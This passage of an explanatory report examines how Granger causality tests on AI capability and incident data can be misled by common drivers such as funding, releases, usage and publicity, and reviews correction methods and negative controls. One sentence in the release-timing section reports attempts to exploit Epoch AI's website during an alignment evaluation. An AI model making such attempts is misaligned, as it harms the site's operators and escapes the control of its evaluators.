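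They also looked for structural breaks at four AI milestones in 2022, including the release of ChatGPT, and used the other eight months of the year for comparison. The strongest apparent break was in February, which had no milestone, and the month of ChatGPT's release ranked 11th out of 12. But the overall change in the estimated links was largest around that release. Twelve months of data on each side of a possible break is too little to tell which measure is more reliable.

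### Two studies with significant results

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, study whether the rise in technology shares is a bubble. They estimate how much of the NASDAQ index IT investment, productivity and patents explain, then test whether the remainder grows explosively. This method is less reliable if a bubble raises investment or patenting, so they use Granger tests to look for links between the three measures and stock returns.

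For January 2023 to December 2025, the tests found no significant link in either direction, with p-values from 0.25 to 0.87. In a second AI-era subsample, which the paper treats as non-speculative, four of the six tests were significant at the 5% level. Investment, productivity and patents each predicted returns (p = 0.019, 0.015 and 0.005), and returns predicted productivity (p = 0.016). Chance alone would produce 0.3 significant results in six tests, on average.

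Chen and colleagues expected this contrast because technology and share prices should influence each other in normal times, whereas a bubble should leave technology unaffected. They call the evidence supportive but not conclusive. The samples are small, with 33 to 35 monthly observations in the speculative period and 36 in the other, so the tests on the speculative period could easily have missed links as strong as those found in the other. They also did not test whether the two periods differ.

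The larger problem is that Chen and colleagues made some of their monthly series from quarterly data by fitting a cubic spline, a smooth curve through the quarterly values. Later values therefore affect earlier months, as they do when capability records are interpolated with straight lines, so investment could seem to lead share prices that it actually responded to. Thirty-six months also contain only 12 quarterly figures. The patent result, which is the strongest, may not have this problem if the patent counts were originally monthly.

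*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) tests whether one country's share of AI publications helps predict another's, using annual data for China, the United States, the European Union and India. Two of the 12 directed pairs were significant at the 5% level. The US share predicted China's (p = 0.017), and the EU share predicted the US share (p = 0.039). If the tests were independent and no share helped predict any other, two or more such results would occur about 12% of the time. Neither result is significant at 0.0042, the threshold after correcting for 12 tests, and Hung treats them only as hypotheses for further work.

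Another reason to discount these results is that each series has just 26 values. Hung also tested the shares themselves instead of their changes. China's share rose from 5% to 36% of the world total, and the usual significance thresholds are unreliable for series with such trends. He found breaks in the trends, in 2012 for China, the EU and India and in 2006 for the United States, but the description of the Granger test doesn't mention adjusting for them.

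Shares of a fixed total are also related by arithmetic, since one country's gain is a loss for the others. The recorded shares contain errors because the source database lists authors' institutions for only about 51% of AI publications. As in the earlier example of noisy compute estimates, errors in China's recorded share could be enough for the US share to improve the forecast.

### What the tests have yielded

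| Study | Question | Data | Result | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu | Do online government services predict recorded AI incidents? | 10 countries, yearly, 2016–2024 | Fewer years with an incident; borderline significance | Leaves out past incidents; few countries |
| Bin Ramli | Do research papers predict training compute? | At most 43 quarters, 2016–2026 | No lead in any of 8 topics | Low power; noisy paper counts |
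| Rafe and Das | Do AI patents predict public searches? | 120 months, 2014–2023 | Error about 7% higher without patents; not significant | 12 months of test forecasts |
| Chen and colleagues | Do technology measures and stock returns predict each other? | Two AI-era samples of 33–36 months | 4 of 12 tests significant, all in one sample | Interpolation uses later values |
| Hung | Do national publication shares predict each other? | 26 years, 2000–2025 | 2 of 12 tests significant; none after correction | Trending shares of a fixed total |

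Bin Ramli, Chen and colleagues, and Hung ran a total of 32 Granger tests on these AI-related series. Six had p-values below 0.05, compared with 1.6 expected by chance. But four of the six come from a single sample of 36 months, and none would remain significant after correcting for the 12 AI-related tests in its own study. The one out-of-sample comparison, by Rafe and Das, found an improvement too small to distinguish from zero.

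Granger tests have not yet found a lead in AI data that a forecaster could rely on. This is only weak evidence that no such leads exist, since most of the tests could have missed a moderate one. Even a highly significant result would have been hard to interpret, because each of the 32 tests used only two series and did not control for funding, product releases or anything else that might have moved both.

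## How a common driver produces a lead without a causal link

Suppose investors put more money into AI. Developers spend some of it on training better models and some on reaching more users, and a few of the new users come to harm. If the better models appear before the harm, capability will lead incidents, even if a strong model is no more dangerous to its users than a weak one. A test that includes only capability and incidents cannot distinguish this from a causal effect of capability on incidents, and all 32 tests in the previous section used only two series.

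*From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (Elvira, 2026) gives a medical example in which breathing drives both heart rate and blood pressure, and neither of these affects the other. A researcher who measures heart rate and blood pressure but not breathing may still find that one has Granger precedence over the other.

### A lead made entirely by a third series

Let z be a common driver such as funding, x capability and y incidents, all measured as deviations from their trends. The driver moves capability after one quarter and incidents after three:

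xₜ = zₜ₋₁ + uₜ

yₜ = zₜ₋₃ + vₜ

Here u and v are noise. The driver has a variance of 1, each noise term has a variance of 0.25, and all three are independent of each other and from quarter to quarter. Capability does not appear in the equation for incidents, so it has no effect on them. Granger used an example of the same form in 1980, with delays of one and two periods. *Causality Networks* (Chattopadhyay, 2014) reproduces it.

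Capability two quarters ago was

xₜ₋₂ = zₜ₋₃ + uₜ₋₂

This contains the same value of the driver, zₜ₋₃, as this quarter's incidents. The covariance of the two is therefore the variance of z, which is 1. Each series has a total variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so

correlation of xₜ₋₂ and yₜ = 1 / √(1.25 × 1.25) = 0.8

Capability two quarters earlier thus explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in incidents. Past incidents explain none of it, because they contain only older values of the driver. With 36 usable quarters, two lags of each series and 31 degrees of freedom, a sample with exactly these proportions gives

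F = (0.64 / 2) / (0.36 / 31) ≈ 28

The p-value for capability leading incidents is about 1 in 7 million. Past incidents don't help predict capability, because this quarter's capability depends on zₜ₋₁ and past incidents contain only zₜ₋₄ and earlier values. The analyst would see a strong lead of capability over incidents and no sign of the reverse.

The direction of the lead depends only on which series responds to the driver first, and its length is the difference between the two delays, here 3 − 1 = 2 quarters. A test with only one lag would miss this lead. If the driver instead reached incidents after one quarter and capability after three, incidents would lead capability by two quarters, with the same F of 28.

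A longer sample strengthens the false impression of a causal link. With 100 usable quarters, F would be about 84. If the delays stayed the same, the lead would also pass an out-of-sample test, because past capability does cut the typical forecast error by 40%. Finding the same lead in several countries or periods does not rule out a common driver. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity*, point out that if a hidden driver works the same way everywhere, the false links it produces are as stable as genuine ones.

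A forecaster could use this lead to predict incidents, but a regulator could not use it to reduce them. The coefficient of 0.8 on xₜ₋₂ means that when capability is one point lower, the regression predicts 0.8 fewer incidents two quarters later, but lowering capability would not prevent any. If the regulator set capability directly, capability would stop following the driver and would no longer predict incidents.

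### Controlling for an imperfect measure of the driver

With perfect data on z, adding zₜ₋₃ to the regression would remove the false lead, because only noise would remain in incidents and past capability would explain nothing more. But an analyst who gave z the same two lags as the other series would include only zₜ₋₁ and zₜ₋₂, neither of which affects this quarter's incidents, and the false lead would remain at full strength.

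In practice the analyst has only a proxy, an available series that measures the driver with error. Let the proxy be z plus independent noise with a variance of 0.5, which gives it a total variance of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.82 with the true driver. Subtracting what the proxy explains leaves

covariance of xₜ₋₂ and yₜ = 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.333

variance of each = 1.25 − 1/1.5 = 0.583

partial correlation = 0.333 / 0.583 ≈ 0.57

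Capability still explains 33% of the variance that remains. With three lags of the proxy in the equation, 36 usable quarters leave 28 degrees of freedom. F is about 6.8, and the p-value is about 0.004. An analyst could report that the lead "survives controlling for funding" even though funding produced all of it.

This happens because capability is also a measure of the driver, and in this example a better one than the proxy. The noise in capability has half the variance of the noise in the proxy, so the regression coefficient is 0.57 for capability and 0.29 for the proxy. For a typical sample of this size to show no significant lead, the proxy's noise variance would have to be below about 0.24.

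In *Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network*, Meng (2020) warns that researchers often treat proxies as the driver itself, and that different proxies can lead to different conclusions. Meng tried to reconstruct the hidden driver from the observed series with a neural network, but the results on fully simulated data were poor.

### Tobin on money and income

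Economists argued for a long time about this problem. In the 1960s Milton Friedman and other monetarists held that erratic changes in the money supply were the main cause of booms and recessions. Part of their evidence was that money growth tended to move before income.

James Tobin replied with two model economies in *Money and Income* (1969, published in a journal in 1970). In one, which he called ultra-Keynesian, money has no effect on anything. In the other, which follows Friedman's ideas, money drives the business cycle. Tobin worked out which series would lead in each.

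Tobin (1969) compared an ultra-Keynesian model economy, in which money has no effect on income, with one based on Friedman's theory, in which it does. He reported that the ultra-Keynesian economy looked more like a case of money causing income. Its leads and lags also matched those that Friedman and Anna Schwartz had found in real data, while those implied by Friedman's theory did not. Sims (2011), in *Statistical Modeling of Monetary Policy and Its Effects*, explains that other variables can move the money stock in the ultra-Keynesian economy and so create the observed timing.

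Friedman answered that he knew better than to take timing as evidence of causation. In *The causal direction between money and prices*, Hoover concludes that both men implicitly thought of a cause as something one can use to control its effect, rather than something that comes before it.

In Tobin's example, a statistician finds that shoe sales closely follow gross national product, and someone proposes to stabilize the economy by making shoe production grow at exactly 4% a year. The plan would fail because shoe producers respond to the economy. Tobin thought the Federal Reserve had likewise supplied money when the economy demanded it. Developers who buy computing power to meet expected demand are in a similar position, so finding that compute leads incidents would not be enough to justify a cap on compute.

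Some of the evidence in the money debate compared changes in money with the level of income, which can produce a lead by arithmetic alone. In a regular cycle, a series rises fastest a quarter of a cycle before it peaks. If AI investment and incidents rose and fell together in a four-year cycle, growth in investment would peak a year before the number of incidents. An analyst who compares new compute per quarter with the level of incidents should expect some such lead.

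Tobin's models had no random element, so nobody could test them statistically. Sims provided a test in 1972. He reasoned that if income also influenced money, future money should help explain present income. He found that it did not, which supported the monetarists' equation. Yet in his Nobel lecture, Sims writes that the monetarists' view of what drives business cycles was "essentially incorrect".

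In 1978 Mehra tested the opposite equation, in which income and interest rates explain money, and found that it also passed. Sims then put all the variables into one VAR (the study described in the first section) and found that past interest rates predicted much of the movement in money. In 1989 he showed that if a central bank raises interest rates when money grows faster, money can appear to cause income without income appearing to cause money, even in a model where monetary policy has almost no effect on the real economy.

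### When false precedence runs both ways

Some economists have argued that a hidden common driver usually produces precedence in both directions. Maziarz reports 1977 simulations by Sims in which a third series drove two others, and two-way precedence was more likely than one-way. Maziarz therefore recommends suspecting a common driver when a test finds precedence in both directions. Chattopadhyay cites the same work for the claim that one-way false precedence is unlikely in physical systems. If this held for AI, a finding that capability leads incidents but not the reverse would count against a common driver.

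The worked example produced perfectly one-way precedence, but its driver was unusual in being independent from quarter to quarter. Real drivers persist, so if funding is high this quarter, it will probably be high next quarter too. Any series that carries information about past funding can then help predict every series that funding affects.

In the table, the driver keeps 80% of its value from one quarter to the next. A series' own last two values leave some of its variance unexplained, and each figure is the share of that remainder explained by adding the last two values of the other series. The figures are population values, so they contain no sampling error.

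| Driver | Delays to capability and incidents | Noise variance in capability and incidents | Capability predicts incidents | Incidents predict capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent each quarter | 1 and 3 quarters | 0.25 and 0.25 | 64% | 0% |
| Persistent | 1 and 3 quarters | 0.25 and 0.25 | 46% | 0.3% |
| Persistent | Equal | 0.25 and 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
| Persistent | Equal | 0.05 and 1 | 14% | 0.3% |

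When the driver persists, each series precedes the other in every row, as the argument from Sims's simulations predicts. But with delays of one and three quarters, the reverse link explains only 0.3% of the variance. No AI series is long enough to detect an effect that small, so the test would show a one-way lead. With equal delays and equal noise, the link in each direction explains 6% of the variance, and a test on 38 quarters would usually miss both links.

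In the last row, the driver reaches both series at the same time, yet capability still seems to lead. The series differ only in that capability is measured more precisely, so its past is a better guide to the driver. This case is quite realistic because incident counts are probably much noisier than capability scores.

A hidden driver therefore produces clear two-way precedence only when the sample is large and the driver persists, reaches both series after similar delays and is hard to see in either one. Two different drivers can have the same effect if one reaches capability first and the other reaches incidents first. A one-way result from a short AI series is very weak evidence against a common driver, and a two-way result doesn't prove there is one, since real feedback or infrequent sampling can also produce it.

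*Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) reached a similar conclusion by simulation. The two simulated series had no effect on each other but shared a hidden driver with effects over up to five periods. A standard test on the two visible series could not determine whether a third had driven both.

### Four candidates in AI

Funding, release timing, usage and publicity could each move both capability and recorded incidents. The series that responds first will seem to lead, so the delays matter more than how strongly each series responds. The delays in this table are rough assumptions, because nobody has estimated them.

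| Driver | Delay to capability scores | Delay to recorded incidents | Which would seem to lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | 2–6 quarters | 3–8 quarters | Probably capability |
| Release timing | None | 0–2 quarters | Capability |
| Usage | 4 quarters or more | 0–2 quarters | Incidents |
| Publicity | 4 quarters or more, if any | 0–1 quarter | Incidents |

If a test finds that capability leads incidents, funding and release timing are therefore the main candidates for a common driver. Usage and publicity would more likely make incidents lead capability, although capability can also affect incidents through either of them.

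### Funding

Most AI spending goes into chips and data centers, and a few companies account for much of it. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) that the four companies' capital spending would rise 77% in 2026, from about $410 billion in 2025. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives Bloomberg's figures for the same companies as $359 billion in 2025 and around $650 billion planned for 2026. They spent $31 billion a decade earlier.

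The two counts agree fairly well on growth, at 77% and 81%, but not on the amounts. An analyst who took 2025 from one and 2026 from the other would get a rise of 59% or 102%. Company filings are better for a precedence test, and Epoch AI has used them to build a quarterly series for these four companies and Oracle.

The link from this spending to computing power is well measured. According to Epoch AI, the same five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Developers' own spending has risen even faster. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In the same quarter, the total computing power of the Google AI chips shipped by its supplier Broadcom doubled.

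How much of this goes into training is less clear, because the same chips also run finished models for users. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Funding thus increases both the resources for better models and the capacity to serve users. The extra use then plausibly leads to more incidents, but nobody has measured how many incidents a given amount of investment produces or how long they take to appear.

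Capital spending is also a proxy of the kind analyzed above. It includes assets that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out much of the private investment in AI developers. Controlling for capital spending would probably weaken a false lead but not remove it.

Funding produces a false lead only if it speeds up or slows down and capability and incidents then do the same after different delays. Funding would change first, then compute, then capability, then incidents, with each change probably spread over several quarters because data centers take time to build. Steady growth in funding would not create a lead by itself, because each series could then be predicted from its own past.

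Companies also invest because they expect demand, which makes funding harder to interpret. Sims recalls that the economist Fischer Black never trusted the lead of money over income, because share prices would show the same lead. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so they predict many later events they don't cause. Capital spending could predict AI incidents in the same way if companies correctly foresee how many people will use their products.

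Funding may be a result of progress as well as its cause. If a record-setting model attracts investors, and their money pays for a wider rollout that leads to incidents, then capability caused those incidents through funding. An analyst who controls for funding would then remove a real effect.

### Release timing

Funding affects the series over years, but a model launch can move several of them on one day. When a developer releases a model, the public begins to use it, and analysts usually enter its training compute and capability score under the release date. The compute and capability series then rise in the same quarter, whatever the true delay between them.

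Incidents follow more slowly because people take time to adopt a product and the press takes time to report harm. Suppose a launch brings in half its new users in the first quarter, 30% in the second and 20% in the third, and every user has the same small chance of being harmed. The whole jump in capability falls in the first quarter, but half the rise in incidents comes later. Past capability scores can help predict that later half because they indicate the size of the launch more clearly than noisy incident counts do.

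In this example, incidents rise because the developer launched a product and promoted it. They would have risen just as much if the new model had been no better than the old one. If release timing causes a lead, incidents should also rise after launches that set no record, such as a new app or a free version of an existing model. The effect should be largest soon after each launch and fade as adoption slows, whereas funding would produce a smoother pattern.

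Release dates and scores are public, so the effect of a launch on the capability series is measured almost perfectly. For most models, the effect of a launch on use is only plausible, because developers rarely publish user numbers for each model. Quarterly data are also a poor way to study launches, because Epoch AI's table of record-setting models has at least one in every quarter, leaving no quarter without a record for comparison.

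Testing before a release can reverse the order. Outside evaluators often get access to a model before the public does, and a test can cause an incident. The attempts to exploit Epoch AI's website, mentioned earlier, took place in October 2026 during another organization's alignment evaluation. If such incidents become common and happen before the model's score is published, the incident series will lead the capability series.

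### Usage

OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Tech.eu had put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million in October 2025, so the total rose by up to 50% in about a year. If the risk per user had stayed the same, incidents would have risen by the same proportion.

Other measures of usage have grown much faster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, combines several of them into an index that covers users of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. From 2023 to 2025 this index rose about 19-fold, while a similar index of incidents, which combines AIID entries, lawsuits and companies' reports of misuse, rose less than fourfold.

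Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80%, which Trout and colleagues take as a sign that AI systems are becoming more reliable. The direction of the result is fairly robust, since the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions they calculated with one or two data sources left out. But their estimate of usage growth ranges from 15-fold to 34-fold depending on which single source is left out. A control for usage could thus be a very noisy proxy, depending on which measure the analyst chooses.

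Their data show that usage and recorded incidents have grown together, but three annual values are too few to establish which came first. In principle, usage almost certainly affects incidents, because a system that nobody uses can hardly harm anyone. But the size of that effect is unknown for most kinds of harm, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of exposure.

Usage affects capability more slowly than it affects incidents. More users bring in revenue, which pays for chips that developers use to train better models. This probably takes a year or more, while new users can be harmed on their first day. If usage rose for reasons unrelated to capability, such as a price cut or a deal with a phone maker, incidents would rise first and capability later. Usage is therefore unlikely to be the common driver behind a lead of capability over incidents.

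Usage is much more likely to be a step between capability and incidents than a common driver of both, since better models attract more users. Elvira distinguishes a hidden intermediate step from a hidden common driver. If an unmeasured series lies between two others, changing the first does change the last, and the analyst's only mistake is to think the effect is direct. If usage is such a step, holding back a more capable model would prevent incidents by limiting usage, even if the model were no more dangerous per use. Usage data alone cannot show how much of the growth in usage came from better models and how much from price, marketing or habit.

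### Publicity

Publicity can raise the number of recorded incidents without any change in harm, because it affects several of the reporting steps described earlier. Trout and colleagues warn that this attention bias makes AIID counts rise with usage, which is the relationship they wanted to measure. They also describe an opposite effect, in which the press loses interest in individual incidents as AI becomes routine, and they suspect that this effect is stronger.

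Companies' own data have a related bias. OpenAI's content-moderation reports and actions grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. Trout and colleagues think the growth in reports and actions partly reflects more investment in detection, since a company that searches harder finds more violations. Public criticism could well prompt such searches, although their data do not show that it did.

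The best measured case is the slight rise in AIID entries after the Cruise accident, but it was not significant, so it only suggests an effect of publicity. The OECD observed that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. This shows that AI coverage has grown faster than incidents, but not that one caused the other.

The link from publicity to capability is weaker still. Attention may attract investors whose money may pay for better models, but this would take years and nobody has measured it. Publicity could act faster through testing, because a much-discussed model may get more benchmark scores and get them sooner. That would change when scores appear in the data without changing how good the model is.

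Publicity, like usage, is more likely to be an intermediate step than a common driver. A record-setting model makes headlines, which prompt people to report incidents, including old ones. Capability then affects the recorded count, so the lead is causal in a narrow sense, but delaying the model would reduce reports without preventing any harm.

The pattern would depend on how the analyst dates incidents. With report dates, the count would rise within weeks of the headlines, across many kinds of harm, including ones unrelated to the new model. With occurrence dates, reports of old incidents would be counted in earlier months, so the rise could begin before the model came out, and incidents would seem to lead capability. Companies must file official collision reports regardless of press interest, so those reports should show neither effect.

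## Ways to test for a common driver

An analyst who finds that capability leads incidents can look for a common driver with different statistics or with a better comparison. The statistical methods take less work because most need only the series already in the VAR, but researchers developed them for far longer records than AI has. A better comparison requires someone to sort the incidents by system, developer and date.

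### Adding measured drivers to the VAR

The simplest check is to collect a series for each suspected driver, add its past values to the incident equation and test again whether capability leads incidents. If the lead disappears, the driver may explain it, although the lead also disappears if the driver is a step between capability and incidents. If the lead remains, the analyst can rule out only drivers that the data measure well, because controlling for a noisy proxy may not remove a false lead.

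The control also needs enough lags to cover the driver's delay, which leaves few degrees of freedom in a short sample. Giving funding, releases, usage and publicity six lags each adds 24 coefficients. With 36 usable quarters and two lags each of capability and incidents, only 7 degrees of freedom remain. Past capability would then have to explain 58% of the remaining variance to be significant. Using each driver's average over the last six quarters adds only four coefficients and lowers the requirement to 20%. This works well only if the driver's effect is spread fairly evenly over those quarters. If funding affects incidents after exactly three quarters, part of the false lead will remain.

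Knowledge of the subject can also reduce the number of coefficients to estimate. Elvira describes recordings of electrical activity in the heart, where researchers ruled out direct links between distant electrodes before testing the other links. An analyst of AI data could leave this year's usage out of the equation for compute if the models in question finished training last year. The result then depends on that knowledge being correct.

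A driver may also act in a nonlinear way, for example if extra funding matters only above some level. Tan, Zanoria and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation*, handle this in three steps:

1. Train a machine learning model to predict each series, and its past values, from the past of the drivers. Train it on one stretch of time and apply it to the next.
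2. Subtract the predictions, which leaves the part of each series that the drivers do not explain.
3. Regress what is left of each series on what is left of the past values.

This is called orthogonalized estimation, because small errors in the first step hardly affect the coefficients in the third. On simulated data with nonlinear drivers, 4.7% of the links it found were false, compared with 12.9% for an ordinary VAR. But it can't adjust for drivers that the analyst hasn't measured, and it needs enough data to learn the shape of each driver's effect. If the analyst fits a straight line to the whole sample in the first step, the coefficients are the same as in a VAR that includes the drivers.

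### Corrections without a measure of the driver

Partial Granger causality tries to remove a hidden driver by using the errors of the regressions. If something unmeasured pushes up incidents and a third series, such as news coverage, in the same quarter, the errors in both equations will be large in that quarter. The method therefore calculates the variance of the incident errors without the part they share with the news errors:

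adjusted variance = var(e) − cov(e, n)² / var(n)

Here e is the error for incidents and n is the error for news. The analyst calculates this with and without past capability in the equations, and takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two results as the strength of the lead.

Arai (2019), in *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence*, argues that this method removes the correlation between incidents and news, whereas a false lead of capability over incidents comes from the correlation between capability and incidents. The method also corrects only for drivers that reach both series at the same time, but Arai's simulations show that a driver without memory creates a false lead only if it reaches them at different times.

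Arai's own variant removes the shared part of capability and incidents. With X for capability and Y for incidents, the model is

Xₜ = bXₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

Yₜ = aYₜ₋₁ + cXₜ₋₁ + ηξₜ₋₁ + ωₜ

The analyst first predicts capability from its own past and keeps the prediction errors, ξ. The equation for incidents then includes both last quarter's capability, with coefficient c, and last quarter's prediction error. A hidden driver should act through the prediction error, so a significant c counts as a real effect of capability on incidents.

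Substituting the first equation into the second shows what the test depends on:

cXₜ₋₁ + ηξₜ₋₁ = cbXₜ₋₂ + (c + η)ξₜ₋₁

The coefficient on the surprise is c + η, which combines the real effect with the hidden driver's effect. Only the older value, Xₜ₋₂, can separate the two. If capability has no momentum of its own (b = 0), the older value drops out and the test is impossible, as in the previous section's first example, where each quarter's capability was unrelated to the last. If the driver persists, as funding probably does, older capability carries information about it and the test can again find a false effect. Arai excludes persistent drivers and also assumes that incidents do not affect capability.

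Another correction is time reversal. The analyst measures how much more capability helps to predict incidents than incidents help to predict capability, then reverses the order of the data and measures the difference again. A real one-way lead should shrink or change direction. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* proves that it shrinks for linear series with one-way influence and unrelated errors.

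Reversal is good at exposing false leads that come from noise. In the earlier example, a driver reached both series at once, and capability led only because it had less noise. The correlation between those two series is the same in both directions of time, so capability still appears to lead when the data are reversed, and the analyst can reject the lead.

However, a common driver that affects the two series with unequal delays still passes this test. In the previous section's first example, the false lead ran only from capability to incidents. When the series are reversed in time, the lead also reverses, as a real one should. Incidents then lead capability by two quarters and explain 64% of its variance, while capability explains none of the variance in incidents. The same paper's simulations showed that time reversal could not rule out a hidden common driver.

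### Methods that allow for hidden causes

Older capability scores can help distinguish a hidden driver from a real effect of capability on incidents. If capability causes incidents, a high score three quarters ago matters only because it raised the score two quarters ago, so it should add nothing once the later score is known. If a hidden driver with no memory is responsible instead, the older score does not predict incidents by itself but becomes informative alongside the later one. A low score followed by a high one suggests that the driver was strong in between, and therefore that more incidents will follow.

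The algorithm tsFCI, which Entner and Hoyer published in 2010, searches for such patterns. Gerhardus and Runge (2020), in *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders*, describe it as a version for time series of an older algorithm, FCI. In outline, the procedure is:

1. Link every pair of values up to a chosen maximum lag.
2. Remove a link if the two values are unrelated once some set of other values is held constant.
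3. Give the remaining links a direction where the pattern and the order in time allow it.

A double-headed arrow means that neither value causes the other and that they share a hidden cause. A circle at one end of a link means that the data are not enough to determine whether the value at that end causes the other.

When each series depends strongly on its own past, the tests in the second step are weak. Gerhardus and Runge therefore developed LPCMCI, which finds some likely causes of each value early on and holds them constant in later tests. This removes much of the noise, and in their simulations LPCMCI found many more true links than earlier algorithms did.

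Their test on real data used three years of daily flow in three Bavarian rivers, where rain can act as a common driver. LPCMCI put a double-headed arrow between the Iller and the Isar, which is plausible because the same weather affects both. But with some settings it also reported that the Isar affects the Danube at Dillingen, although the Isar joins the Danube downstream of that town. Reiser (2022), in *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders*, evaluated LPCMCI separately and found it much better than guessing but still far from optimal. LPCMCI did worst on lagged links, which are the kind that matter here.

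LPCMCI assumes that the relations between the series do not change over time and that no effects cancel out. The second assumption fails in the earlier case where capability caused incidents without having precedence over them. Gerhardus and Runge found that LPCMCI's refinements made the results worse for discrete data, such as incident counts.

Mastakouri, Schölkopf and Janzing (2020), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for causal feature selection in time series*, reduce the search to two tests for each candidate cause. For capability, incidents and a lag of two quarters, the conditions are:

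- Xₜ₋₂ is related to Yₜ, with Yₜ₋₁ held constant;
- Xₜ₋₃ is unrelated to Yₜ, with Xₜ₋₂ and Yₜ₋₁ held constant.

With more series, the analyst also holds constant one past value of each additional series. If both conditions are true and the usual assumptions of these methods are met, capability causes incidents, even if there are hidden drivers elsewhere. The converse, that both conditions are true whenever capability causes incidents, needs more assumptions, including that any hidden driver directly affecting incidents has no memory. If these assumptions fail, the method can miss real causes.

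Short samples create a different problem, because the second condition requires a test to find nothing. Suppose a hidden driver with a variance of 1 moves both series, and capability also keeps half its value each quarter:

Xₜ = 0.5Xₜ₋₁ + zₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Yₜ = zₜ₋₃ + vₜ

The noise terms have a variance of 0.25, as before. Older capability then has a partial correlation of −0.46 with incidents. Mastakouri and colleagues accept independence if the p-value is above 0.2. With 36 usable quarters, this test would miss the driver only about 7% of the time. If the driver keeps 80% of its value each quarter, the partial correlation shrinks to −0.28 and the test would miss the driver about 37% of the time. The method would then often identify capability as a cause when it has no effect.

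The method's results on European dairy prices are encouraging, but they come from only three small datasets. The price of raw milk should affect that of butter, and the method found this link in both countries with raw milk data, though it also wrongly identified Edam cheese as a cause in Germany. For the United Kingdom, where the milk price was missing and could act as a hidden driver, it correctly found no cause.

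*Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery* (Adedayo, 2026) proposes a way to check whether the data are missing something relevant. The analyst looks for links from one period to the next while holding one past period constant, then two, and so on up to seven. If the series contain everything relevant, the links should stop changing as more periods are added. In ten simulations without a hidden driver, the links never changed. In ten with a persistent hidden driver, they changed in all ten under one version of the method and in eight under another.

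A change may point to a common driver, but missing lags, measurement error, a shift in the relations between the series or chance can also produce one. In recordings of zebrafish neurons, including one extra period removed a net 8 to 27% of the links, but the links in simulated data without hidden memory often changed as much.

### What 40 quarters allow

| Method | Observations in the simulations | Use with about 40 quarters |
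|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalized estimation | More than 2,500 | None beyond a VAR with measured drivers |
| Arai's variant | 75 to 3,000 | None; false links appeared in small samples |
| Time reversal | 400 to 4,000 | Could expose a false lead due to noise if it is very strong |
| LPCMCI | Mostly 500 | Little; most real links would drop out |
| Conditions of Mastakouri and colleagues | 500 to 3,000 | A failed test on older capability counts against a causal link |
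| Conditioning depth | 2,000 | None; seven lags of three series leave 9 degrees of freedom |

With so little data, none of these methods can rule out a common driver as the explanation for a lead. A VAR with one or two well-measured drivers is the best statistical option, and the test on older capability is easy to add. A significant result from that test is a reason to suspect a hidden driver, but a non-significant result is only weak evidence against one.

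### Negative controls

A negative control is a series that the supposed cause cannot affect but a common driver would. If capability also leads that series, a common driver is likely. Incidents with older systems are a natural choice. A new language model cannot make a facial recognition system that police bought in 2019 misidentify someone, but more press coverage of AI could bring more of the resulting wrongful arrests to light.

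The analyst should choose the control and decide which incidents belong in it before running any test. The analyst can then fit the same equation, with the same lags and dates, to incidents with new systems and to the control, and test whether the capability coefficients differ. Suppose the control is incidents with old systems, and an extra point of capability predicts 3% more incidents with new systems and 2% more with old ones. If publicity affects both equally, it accounts for two of the three percentage points.

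Small numbers make the control imprecise. In a Poisson regression, the standard error of the capability coefficient is roughly

1 / (s√N)

where N is the total number of incidents and s the standard deviation of the capability series, here in quarterly changes. Self-driving cars average 0.59 incidents a month in the AIID, or about 67 in 38 quarters. If s is 3 points, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so an estimate of zero would be compatible with a lead anywhere from −8% to 8% per point. A control that shows no lead is then no reassurance. About 1,000 incidents would narrow the range to ±2%.

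According to Adedayo, negative-control methods assume exclusion and relevance. Exclusion means that capability has no effect on the control. It fails if editors use better language models to search for old cases, or if companies build new models into old products. Relevance means that the driver affects the control. Whether it holds depends on the driver. Facial recognition is a reasonable control for publicity but a poor one for release timing, because the launch of a chatbot doesn't put more facial recognition systems into use.

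To test for publicity as the common driver, the best control is probably incidents that happened before the new model came out. Suppose journalists normally report 12 such incidents in a quarter but report 20 in the quarter after a launch. The new model cannot have caused the extra eight, because they happened before its release. The comparison has to use incidents of similar age, because reports of any incident become rarer with time.

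### Comparing developers and types of incident

Developers release their models at different times, which helps to separate the effect of one release from anything that affects the whole industry. The analyst assigns incidents to developers and fits

log(expected incidents) = developer's baseline + effect of the quarter + c × developer's capability last quarter

The quarter effect absorbs anything that changes every developer's incidents by the same percentage, measured or not, which could include industry-wide funding, general press interest and a change in the database's software. The coefficient c depends only on whether incidents rise more for developers whose models have just improved.

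If capability drives incidents, incidents involving OpenAI's products should have accelerated before those involving Anthropic's, because the capability of OpenAI's models accelerated first. If a driver common to the industry is responsible, both should have accelerated together. A similar test compares types of incident. A jump in the quality of cloned voices should raise voice fraud, but not wrongful arrests.

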